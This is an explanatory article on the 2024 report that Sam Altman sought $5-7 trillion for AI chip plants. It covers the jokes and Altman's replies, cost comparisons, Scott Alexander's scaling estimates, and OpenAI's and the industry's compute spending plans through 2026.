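# The Sam Altman "$7 trillion" meme and AI compute ambitions

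## The February 2024 report and what the $7 trillion was for

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 8 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors about a project to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips, which might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The higher figure became a running joke, and later shorthand for how much AI companies plan to spend on computing power and how few people might control it. The purpose of the money is less clear than the joke implies. Journalists and OpenAI have variously treated the figure as a fundraising target, the cost of one project over many years, and total spending by a whole industry.

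### Chips, fabs and the shortage

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data, and answering users' questions with the finished model takes more. People in the field call the computing power for both "compute". Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. A GPU does thousands of small calculations at the same time, and the mathematics of AI models breaks up into such calculations. AI companies run thousands of GPUs in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with their own large power supplies and cooling systems.

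Nvidia leads the design of AI chips but owns no factories. It pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them in fabrication plants, or "fabs". Samsung and Intel are the other leading manufacturers. The main buyers are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and AI developers such as OpenAI. The three cloud companies also design some chips but outsource the manufacturing, according to Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*. A single advanced fab can cost tens of billions of dollars, and a network of them would take years to build, so supply could not rise quickly when ChatGPT set off a rush for GPUs.

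Altman said repeatedly that OpenAI could not get enough chips. He was already working on a chip venture when OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, and he resumed it when he returned a few days later. In January 2024 Ludlow and colleagues reported that he wanted to raise billions of dollars for a worldwide network of chip factories, in partnership with established manufacturers. Some forecasts of AI chip production fell short of projected demand, and Altman believed the industry had to start building at once to have enough chips by the end of the decade. He had spoken to the Japanese investment group SoftBank and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The talks with G42 alone had been about raising $8 billion to $10 billion.

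### What the Wall Street Journal reported

Less than three weeks later the Journal published a figure at least 500 times as large. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* reproduces the report's opening paragraphs. The Journal's reporters cited "people familiar with the matter" for the news that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), about a project that would cost several trillion dollars. The $5 trillion to $7 trillion range, which includes the story's most famous number, came from a single unnamed source ("one of the people"), and the reporters wrote only that the project "could require raising" that much.

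The plan was for a partnership of OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies to fund new fabs, which existing chipmakers would run. OpenAI would commit to being a significant customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*, and the partners might borrow part of the money. That commitment mattered because a fab loses money without steady orders. Altman spoke of dozens of plants, according to Al Jazeera's *OpenAI's Sam Altman seeking trillions to fund chips for AI, report says*, which also quotes the Journal's description of the sums as "outlandishly large by the standards of corporate fundraising".

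Altman had met Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, as well as SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, and TSMC executives. He wanted to raise the money in the Middle East and have TSMC build and run the plants, preferably in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*. He needed the US government's support and had discussed the project with the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but US officials were wary of giving a foreign government some control over the chip supply.

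OpenAI did not dispute the number at the time. Its spokesperson told the Journal of "productive discussions" about expanding the supply of chips, energy and data centres, and promised details later. The statement appears in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI*. Altman wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build, but he did not say how much they would cost.

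### How large the sum was

The Journal compared the project with two yearly totals. The first was worldwide sales of all chips, including those for phones and cars as well as data centres. These came to $526.8 billion in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023* (2024). The upper figure of $7 trillion equalled about 13 years of sales at that level, and the lower figure of $5 trillion equalled about nine and a half years.

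Annual sales of fab equipment are a closer comparison for a plan to build fabs. The Journal used an estimate of $100 billion for 2023, and at that rate $7 trillion would cover 70 years of purchases. The trade association SEMI (2024) later put the 2023 total at $106.3 billion, which lowers the figure to 66 years. Fortune (2024) wrote that $7 trillion was more than the US federal budget and twice the yearly output of the United Kingdom.

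All these ratios compare the plan's total with a single year's figure, which makes the plan look stranger than it was if the spending would have been spread over many years. No report gave a number of years. Over ten years, for example, $7 trillion comes to $700 billion a year. That is a third more than the world spent on chips in 2023 and seven times what chipmakers spent on machinery, so the plan would still have required a much larger chip industry.

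The industry has since grown a good deal. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles the sales figures, now expects chip sales of $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). In the forecast the Journal cited in 2024, sales didn't reach $1 trillion until 2030. At the 2026 rate, $7 trillion is less than four years of sales.

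SEMI (2026) forecasts chipmaking equipment sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, and at that rate $7 trillion would still cover 42 years of sales. Chip sales have more than tripled since 2023, while equipment sales have grown by about 56 per cent. Memory chips explain part of the difference. WSTS's spring forecast, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond $1.5T 2026* (2026), projects that memory revenue will rise by around 250 per cent in one year. Revenue can grow that fast when prices jump, but the number of fabs cannot, so equipment sales are the better guide to how hard Altman's plan would be to build even now.

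### The pitch to TSMC

Most of what is public about how Altman presented the plan comes from a September 2024 New York Times article by Metz and Mickle, *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, which drew on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. In the original version, the UAE would pay for several chip plants, which can cost as much as $43 billion each. This would lower TSMC's manufacturing costs and let Nvidia supply more chips. OpenAI and other companies would then install those chips in new data centres. Altman and his colleagues discussed putting data centres in the UAE, which had electricity to spare when American developers were struggling to find enough. In private, he compared the plan to electrification, in which people found better uses for power once it became plentiful.

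The full text, which the Oman Observer (2024) reprinted, describes a visit Altman made to TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan shortly after he began raising money. Two people briefed on the conversation said he told TSMC's executives that it would take $7 trillion and "many years" to achieve his vision of 36 chip plants and additional data centres. The executives found this absurd, and one of the two people said they took to calling him a "podcasting bro". They thought even a few extra plants would be very risky because of the money at stake.

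This is second-hand, since a person briefed on a conversation may not have been in the room, and the nickname depends on one such person. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied it in the reply quoted in the article. Its spokesperson, Will Moss, said the company was open to discussing expansion but was focused on its current projects and had "no new investment plans to disclose at this time".

TSMC's C. C. Wei expressed his scepticism on the record on 4 June 2024, the day he became chairman while remaining chief executive. After that day's shareholders' meeting, the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan asked him about Altman's plans. Wei answered that Altman was "too aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe", according to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). His remark supports the story of an outsized request but doesn't confirm the price,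 since he did not mention $7 trillion. The number of plants has better support. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024), Reuters also reported a proposal for "roughly three dozen factories", which TSMC officials considered too many.

TSMC had a commercial reason to refuse. It wanted to keep any new fab at least 80 per cent busy and feared it could not do so with that many fabs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. Most of a fab's cost is the building and the machines, which the owner pays for whether or not customers place orders. If the AI boom had faded, TSMC would have been left with empty plants.

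That fear now looks less well founded. Wei told reporters at the June 2026 shareholders' meeting that "customer demand is so high, and we can only support so much", as The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices* reports. Altman had returned to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in the autumn of 2025 to press for more capacity and for priority on OpenAI's orders, according to an article on Magzter. TSMC may have underestimated demand, and it is now short of capacity, but that doesn't mean 36 more plants would all have had customers.

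### What the $7 trillion would have covered

Fortune wrote that Altman "wants to raise up to $7 trillion", and Tom's Hardware and many readers understood the report the same way, as one man asking investors for more than the US government spends in a year. The Journal's wording only partly supports this reading. The paper described a project that might require that much, with several kinds of partner paying, but it presented the whole project as Altman's fundraising, so readers could easily mistake the project's possible cost for the sum he was seeking from investors.

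Stephanie Palazzolo challenged that version a week later in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*. She wrote that Altman had privately told people the figure was the total all participants would have to invest over a period of years, in everything from land and power for data centres to making the chips. Altman had an obvious interest in making the number sound less wild. But the people who described the TSMC meeting to the New York Times, at least one of whom was not inclined to flatter him, gave much the same account, in which the figure covered many years of spending on both plants and data centres.

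The cost of the plants supports the same conclusion. At $43 billion each, the top of the range that Metz and Mickle give, 36 plants would cost about $1.55 trillion, or 22 per cent of $7 trillion. At the $20 billion to $30 billion that Tom's Hardware gave as the going rate in early 2024, they would cost between $0.7 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Either way, well over $5 trillion would be left for data centres, the chips inside them and the power to run them. In September 2024 OpenAI proposed data centres to the White House that would each cost $100 billion and hold two million AI chips, and the remainder would have paid for more than 50 of those. If the TSMC account is right, "$7 trillion for chip factories" is a misnomer, because most of the money would have gone on using chips rather than making them.

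OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later told the New York Times that the company was not considering multitrillion-dollar projects and never had been. She said the world's AI infrastructure, "fully built out by everyone", might cost trillions over several decades, but OpenAI was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also talking about the whole industry when he said in February 2024 that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years. The Information cited his remark as a sign that Altman's figure was not necessarily crazy.

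Bourgeois's "never" is hard to reconcile with the accounts of nine people in the same article, who said that Altman had proposed a multitrillion-dollar effort and then scaled it down to hundreds of billions. Her statement might be literally true if OpenAI counted only its own share of the spending. But by the nine people's account, Altman had still asked investors, chipmakers and officials to join a project costing trillions. The evidence best supports treating the figure as a total for the whole project, shared among many partners and spread over many years. None of these accounts describes him asking any one investor for $7 trillion, and the only sum they link to a named backer of the chip venture is the $8 billion to $10 billion he discussed with G42.

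## The jokes, and how Altman answered them

The jokes began within a day of the Journal's report, and most were based on the idea that Altman wanted investors to give him the $7 trillion. People made fun of the size of the sum, Altman's salesmanship and the chip industry, often while raising a serious objection.

### Jokes about the size of the sum

One of the first jokes was a wordless clip of the actor Idris Elba coughing and nearly choking in disbelief. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, chose it as the best meme on X. He had watched it about ten times and could not stop laughing. Marcus did not name who posted it, but he wrote about it by 12 February, so it appeared within four days of the report.

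The blogger Scott Alexander opened his Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, also from February, by doubting that this was news. "Everyone wants $7 trillion," he wrote. "I want $7 trillion." He expected that neither he nor Altman would get it. He then made a serious estimate of what future AI models would cost.

Journalists made much the same joke with arithmetic. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that $7 trillion would pay for more than two years of universal health care in the United States. Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) put the sum at 206 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Borrowing it at 4 per cent, roughly the US government's rate, would cost $280 billion a year in interest, or 30 times Nvidia's profits.

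That last comparison assumes that someone borrows the whole sum at once. If many partners had spent the money evenly over 20 years, the first year's spending would have been $350 billion, and the interest on it would have been $14 billion.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* objected to the mockery on similar grounds. It expressed doubt that Altman would get the money but presented the plan as a genuine one that would take 10 or 20 years, long enough for the sum to look less strange. In 1975, when Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft, the world's yearly output was $6 trillion, and by early 2024 Microsoft alone was worth half that. Inflation accounts for a good part of that change, so the example overstates the point.

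### Jokes about Altman as a salesman

Sam Lessin, an investor and former Facebook executive, posted "The Era of Absurdist Capitalism" on X on 9 February. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are 'playing a game of one-upmanship'* (Mollman, 2024) quotes it at length. Lessin thought Altman was copying Elon Musk, who had promised self-driving cars "around the corner" and a crewed flight to Mars by 2024. Lessin said Altman had first frightened people about advanced AI and, when that stopped working, decided to "come up with the biggest number we can think of". He worried that investors would start rewarding absurd claims over discipline.

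Marcus wrote that Altman had "jumped the shark", a phrase for a television series resorting to a ridiculous stunt to keep its audience. Axios also brought up Musk, joking that a project costing trillions seemed "downright mundane" next to colonising Mars. It advised treating the number as "a flag planted in the discourse", meant to spread the idea that no sum is too big to invest in AI.

On 16 February, the technology journalist Eric Newcomer made a more specific accusation. In his half of Renbarger and Newcomer (2024), *OpenAI Generates Videos & Trillion-Dollar Headlines*, he called the number a transparent attempt at anchoring, a bargaining tactic in which one side opens with an extreme figure so that a lower one later seems reasonable. Altman later scaled the plan down to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is equally consistent with anchoring and with a sincere plan that TSMC and others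 turned down. Nobody has shown that Altman or an ally gave the Journal the figure.

### Jokes about the chip industry

On 17 February, Jim Keller wrote, "I can do it for less than $1T." He has designed chips for AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel, and was then running Tenstorrent, a start-up that makes AI processors. His post mocked Altman's price, but his explanation was mostly about the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Legendary chip architect Jim Keller responds to Sam Altman's plan* quotes him as wanting to start by "eliminating the margin stacking", which happens when each company in a supply chain adds its profit on top of the last. If three companies in turn each add 50 per cent, a chip that costs $100 to make sells for about $338.

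Keller counted two or three such layers. Even at the margins in this example, removing them would not be enough to cut $7 trillion to $1 trillion, and he said chips would also have to become much faster, which was "harder but doable". He also had a product to sell, since Tenstorrent was offering an alternative to Nvidia's expensive chips.

Readers of the Tom's Hardware article joined in. One promised to do the job for $750 million, with a $50 million advance, and warned that the offer would not last. Another asked the site to stop mixing up billions and trillions, and a third later reported that the editors had fixed the article.

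In an email that Marcus published, Phil Libin, a chief executive and venture capitalist, joked that he was glad Sony had not persuaded the world to put $7 trillion into factories for Betamax, the home video format that lost to VHS. He meant that nobody yet knew which specialised chips AI would need, so a huge investment in current designs could produce factories for the wrong product.

### Huang's answer in Dubai

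The most quoted joke came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sold most of the AI chips. On 12 February he appeared at the World Governments Summit in Dubai with Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, whose government the Journal had just named as a possible investor in Altman's project. According to Liang and Howarth in *The roast of Sam Altman*, Al Olama began by asking how many GPUs $7 trillion would buy. Huang gave a restrained laugh and answered, "Apparently, all the GPUs."

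He thought the world would not need to spend so much. Nvidia had improved AI performance a million times over in ten years, he said, and forecasts had to allow for more improvement. Someone who assumed that computers would never get faster might conclude that AI needed "14 different planets and three different galaxies and four more Suns". Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip dreams are way off the mark* (2024) quotes him as saying that computers will become faster, "and therefore the total amount that you need is not as much".

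Huang still expected about $1 trillion in new data centres. In this conversation, he put the existing ones at about $1 trillion and expected the total to double in four or five years. Business Insider took this to mean that new AI data centres would cost $2 trillion by 2029, but Data Center Dynamics correctly understood that the total included existing data centres. The $1 trillion for new ones is a seventh of Altman's figure, although his also covered chip plants and power, and probably a longer period.

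Faster chips reduce the number needed for a fixed amount of work, but Huang's argument doesn't account for customers who may want far more work done once it becomes cheaper, as Altman argued the following month. Huang's forecast also looks low beside the $1.80 trillion of chips of all kinds that the industry expects to sell in 2026. And he had a commercial reason to recommend better chips over more factories, since Nvidia's business is selling better chips.

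### What Altman posted and said

Altman's first statement came before the jokes, in his post about the need for more fabs, energy and data centres the day before the Journal's story appeared. The Algorithmic Bridge reproduces the rest of the post, in which he called large-scale AI infrastructure and a resilient supply chain "crucial to economic competitiveness" and added, "openai will try to help!" OpenAI gave the Journal a comment for its story, so Altman may have known it was coming and wanted to make his case first.

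On Sunday 11 February, Altman answered his critics in a post saying that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or "write Substacks" about why "we" were going to fail. Marcus publishes on Substack, a newsletter service. Daniel presents the post as a reply to Marcus, Lessin and Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had warned about the water and minerals such a project would use. Altman named none of them and neither confirmed nor denied the $7 trillion. Marcus replied that the sum might serve OpenAI, "but would it serve humanity?"

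Altman's best-known reply was "Fk it why not 8", which he posted on X, according to The Decoder's *The trillion-dollar question*. Keller replied to that post with his offer to do the job for less than $1 trillion. Progressive Robot, a site that reposted an article about the exchange, shows Keller's post dated 17 February, so Altman posted his no later than that. Renbarger and Newcomer noted that Altman also mocked Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, that week for going to so many parties that it looked "like a full time job".

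The Decoder concluded from the post that Altman did not take the number very seriously. At least one outlet, Wccftech, took the joke literally. Its article *Legendary Chip Designer, Jim Keller, Believes Sam Altman's AI Semiconductor Ambitions Are Costly* said that Altman "believes that he needs to raise a whopping $8 trillion" and described this as eight times Nvidia's market value. Nvidia was worth about $1.7 trillion, so the real ratio was under five.

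On 21 February Altman addressed the number on stage with Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, at the launch of Intel's business making chips for other companies. Altman said the world would need "a lot of compute", but that nobody knew what it would cost. According to Fierce Electronics, he denied having said that it would take $7 trillion and blamed the Journal's unnamed source for the figure. "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess," he said.

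The podcaster Lex Fridman raised the subject again in March, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fridman wrongly told Altman that he had tweeted about needing $7 trillion. Altman said he had not, and that he "never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". When Fridman brought up the line about eight, Altman answered, "Okay, I meme once there's misinformation out in the world." Fridman suggested that the misinformation might contain some insight, and Altman went on to argue that compute would become "the currency of the future".

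Fridman's mistake is understandable. "Why not 8" only makes sense as an increase on 7, and anyone who saw the joke without the news story could easily have thought Altman had proposed the 7 too.

### What he denied

Altman's denial to Fridman covers only a tweet he had not written and a claim about raising money. It leaves open whether he had told people that the whole project would cost $7 trillion. The Information had reported in February that he had done so privately, and according to a later account of his meeting at TSMC, he named the same sum there. These reports don't contradict what he told Fridman, because a project's total cost can differ from the amount one person is raising for it. A developer who says that a new town will cost $2 billion may expect housebuilders, utilities and the government to pay for most of it.

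His remarks at the Intel event are harder to reconcile with the evidence. If Fierce Electronics paraphrased him accurately, he denied having named $7 trillion as the cost, but several people say he did. In the site's direct quotations, he only disparages the anonymous source and says he expects heavy demand for compute. So he may have meant only that nobody could know the final cost, which would be true even if he had been using $7 trillion as a rough estimate.

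Altman's joke was defensible. The Journal's story had blurred the difference between the cost of a project and a request for money, and readers had simplified it further. A full correction might have required him to discuss confidential talks with the UAE, TSMC and American officials. By jokingly adding another trillion, he quickly told people that he was not really asking for such sums, and most readers understood.

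But Altman could have corrected the record without revealing any talks. He could have written that the figure was a total for many companies over many years, as he was already telling people in private. He did not do so in any of these five public statements, although he twice complained about the reporting. The joke also kept the number in circulation and brought him more coverage, including Keller's reply and the articles about it. Even if he never planned this as a bargaining tactic, he gained some of the benefit Newcomer described, because people kept associating him with a sum that made his later plans look modest.

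Altman's joke was a reasonable answer to whether he was asking for $7 trillion, but a poor answer to what he had told people the project would cost, which he has never clearly explained in public.

### Trillions without the joke

By 2025 Altman was talking seriously about spending trillions. At a dinner in August covered by Fortune (2025), he said that people should expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Reportedly Expects OpenAI To Spend Trillions Of Dollars On Infrastructure* (2025) adds that the company was still working out how to pay for it. He predicted that economists would call the plan crazy and said his reply would be, "You know what? Let us do our thing."

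Later that year the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could meet $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. Altman said that revenue was well above $13 billion and invited critics to sell their shares. The Decoder called the question "entirely fair" and reported that people online criticized Altman for answering so bluntly. Gerstner said afterwards that people were "reading too much into Sam being feisty" and that he and Altman had laughed about it.

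## The figure as a measure of how far AI would be scaled up

The $1.4 trillion that Gerstner asked about was more than a hundred times OpenAI's reported yearly revenue. OpenAI wants to spend so much in order to scale, that is, to make AI models more capable by using more compute, data and money. Gardizy (2025) writes in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* that Altman and his rivals believe a bigger cluster of GPUs will produce a stronger model. After joking that everyone wants $7 trillion, Scott Alexander used the rest of his February 2024 post to work out what it would cost to act on that belief.

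### Alexander's arithmetic

Alexander started from rough training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. For GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, he used an estimate of $2.5 billion that he called "extremely unreliable". Each model cost between 25 and 100 times as much as the last, and he settled on 30 as a typical multiple. That gives $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2.25 trillion for GPT-7, which he rounded to $2 trillion. At that price, $7 trillion would train GPT-7 about three times. At the same multiple, GPT-8 would cost more than $60 trillion, and Alexander considered it impossible to build.

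He then asked whether the world had enough computers. Training GPT-4 took perhaps 10²⁵ calculations, and he put the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ calculations per second, so together they could have trained it in under three hours. OpenAI took about six months, so it was using roughly one two-thousandth of the world's capacity. If each of the next three generations needed 30 times as much computing as the last, GPT-7 would need about 15 times the capacity of all the computers that existed in 2024. Computing capacity grows quickly, though, so if each generation took five years, GPT-7 would need only about a third of the world's computers by then.

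Electricity was a harder limit. By the same multiplication, six months of training would take about 10 gigawatts for GPT-6, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and 300 gigawatts for GPT-7. Text was a harder limit still, because more spending could not increase the amount already written. GPT-7 would need quadrillions of tokens, the word fragments that models learn from, and Astral Codex Ten doubted that all the world's text, images and video totaled even a hundred trillion. Models might generate some of their own training data, but in early 2024 nobody knew how to do this well for ordinary prose.

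Alexander's forecast also depended on each new model exciting investors enough, or lowering costs enough, for the next one to be funded. He compared AI investment to an epidemic, which grows if each patient infects more than one other person and dies out if each infects fewer. If GPT-5 disappointed everyone, he wrote, nobody would want to spend $75 billion on GPT-6.

### How the forecast has held up

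OpenAI has since released both GPT-5 and GPT-6. Its full accounts are not public, but GPT-6 can't have cost more than the company's total spending. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI expects to take in about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and spend $45 billion more than that. The total of roughly $80 billion has to cover staff, research and answering users' questions as well as training, so OpenAI can't have spent anything like $75 billion on training GPT-6 alone.

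This doesn't quite refute Alexander, who had warned that a company might use the name GPT-6 for a model that was not a full generation ahead. His prices were for models that improved on their predecessors as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3, and Gardizy reported a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If generations took five years, a true GPT-6 would not be due until about 2033. But the caveat also makes the forecast hard to test, since anyone can explain a cheap model by saying that it wasn't a full generation ahead.

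The weakest part of Alexander's forecast seems to be its assumption that better methods would cut costs tenfold every five years. In March 2026 Altman said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. This is Altman's own figure, and it covers the cost of using a model rather than training one, but it suggests that models can improve a great deal without each one costing 30 times as much as the last.

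Alexander's condition about investors held, though not in the way he described. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things" in launching GPT-5 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*), but investors still put $110 billion into the company in early 2026. They were paying for a business with hundreds of millions of users that needed compute whether or not the newest model was a great leap. Amazon now plans to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, whereas Alexander thought that even Microsoft or Google might have to devote half its resources to a $75 billion model.

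### Altman's case for more compute

Altman's own argument was more about customers than model generations. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he contrasted compute with phone chips. He estimated that about six billion people have phones and replace them every two years, so manufacturers can sell three billion phone chips a year. If they made 30 billion, he said, they would not sell ten times as many phones, because most people only want one.

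Altman thought compute was like energy, in that the amount people use depends on the price. He would use it only to try to cure cancer if it were very expensive, but if it were cheap, he would also have it read his email all day and suggest what to work on. So it made no sense to ask how much compute the world needs without naming a price.

When people can use a resource more efficiently, they may find so many new uses for it that they consume more in total. This effect, known as the Jevons paradox, is a good answer to Huang's argument about faster chips. OpenAI's finance chief cited it in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

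But the argument only shows that people will use more compute when it is cheaper, not that they will spend more on it. If the price falls by 90 per cent and use rises tenfold, sellers earn the same revenue for supplying ten times as much compute. For a multitrillion-dollar investment to pay off, use has to grow faster than prices fall for years. Altman told BlackRock's audience that OpenAI would sell intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. Utilities earn steady returns on expensive equipment, but many have a local monopoly and regulated prices, and OpenAI has neither.

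### Objections about method and resources

Marcus objected that so large an investment would commit the world too early to one method, scaling up models like those behind ChatGPT. Libin made a similar point about chips with his joke about Betamax factories. The cost of a wrong choice depends on what the money buys. If researchers found a better method, a data centre's land, building and power supply would still be useful, but its chips might not be.

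The objection is stronger against a single $7 trillion plan than against what happened, because companies that buy chips every year can change their orders. OpenAI now uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and others, as well as Jalapeño, a chip it designed for running finished models. This variety protects OpenAI if one supplier's design falls behind, but it does less to address Marcus's worry, since OpenAI bought all these chips for the same broad kind of AI.

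Luccioni's objection that the project would use too much water and too many minerals applies however well the models work. Friar wrote that OpenAI's data centre project in Georgia would recirculate its cooling water and undergo a yearly public audit. These commitments answer part of the objection at one site, but they don't settle how much water or how many minerals the whole industry will use.

Altman told Fridman that energy was the hardest part of supplying more compute, ahead of data centres and chips, and he hoped for new nuclear reactors and fusion. Two years later he was confident about power in the long term but said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency to give the industry time to build. Gardizy noted that utilities are reluctant to add power plants they might not need. TSMC gave much the same reason for refusing to build dozens of fabs.

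### OpenAI's plans since 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. At a dinner that August, Altman told reporters to expect spending in the trillions. According to Roytburg, he also said at the dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity.

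In September 2025 Altman gave OpenAI's staff a goal of 250 gigawatts by 2033, about a third of the peak power consumption of the United States. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity running on Nvidia chips. Gardizy, who called the goal aspirational, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at around $50 billion. At that price, 250 gigawatts would cost $12.5 trillion, well above the $7 trillion people had laughed at. The goal was close to the 300 gigawatts that Alexander had calculated for training GPT-7, though Altman's figure covered all of OpenAI's computing.

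The next month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that OpenAI had been trying to explain its plans for a while, but that the world "did not take us literally or seriously" until recently. He also called the spending a "company scale bet". Asked who would pay for deals worth about a trillion dollars, he said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover them, and that OpenAI would help its partners with financing until then.

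By November the commitments had reached $1.4 trillion over eight years, the figure Gerstner asked about. Ma (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* that when Gerstner suggested revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman asked, "How about '27?"

OpenAI then changed the figure several times in 2026. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July it raised that to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A private presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. In December the Wall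 Street Journal still put OpenAI's commitments to the end of the decade at about $750 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

The February figure and the earlier $1.4 trillion cover different periods, and the gap between them is much smaller per year. Many people took the February figure as a retreat. The averages below assume that each 2026 total covers the five years from 2026 to 2030.

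| Date | Total | Kind of sum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Announced plan, four years | $125 billion |
| September 2025 | $12.5 trillion | Implied cost of a goal, about eight years | $1.6 trillion |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments, eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Target for compute | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Forecast for compute | $150 billion |
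| July 2026 | $856 billion | Forecast for compute and infrastructure | $171 billion |

By this measure, OpenAI cut its plans by about a third in February and had restored nearly all of the cut by July. But it no longer plans on the scale of the 250-gigawatt goal. Its deployments of Nvidia equipment through 2030 come to about 12 gigawatts, a twentieth of that goal.

None of these sums is money already spent, and announced amounts can shrink. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Contracts are firmer, but many run for years and depend on data centres that haven't been built. 鲍 and 张, in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, list $138 billion promised to Amazon over eight years, $250 billion to Microsoft with no published schedule,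 and six gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still under development.

### What the industry is spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected to reach $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of the year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the companies' AI spending alone at over $1 trillion by the end of July, about a seventh of $7 trillion.

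The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Its growth rate for 2026 implies that they spent about $465 billion in 2025, for a three-year total of $2.9 trillion. If spending then stayed at $1.5 trillion a year, the companies' total since 2025 would pass $7 trillion during 2030. In 2025, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the world would need to invest nearly $7 trillion in data centres by 2030, including those for ordinary computing.

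Adding OpenAI's commitments to these totals would count some spending twice. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle use their contracts with OpenAI to justify building data centres, and the nine companies' spending already includes the cost of building them. Higher spending also doesn't always buy more compute. TrendForce attributes part of the increase it forecasts for 2027 to more expensive components, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

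If Altman hoped to raise $7 trillion for himself, later events have not made the figure any less absurd. OpenAI's $110 billion round was about four times as large as the largest stock market flotation up to then, but less than 2 per cent of $7 trillion. No one has built the single project he described at TSMC either, and OpenAI's highest forecast for its own spending to 2030 is about an eighth of that project's price.

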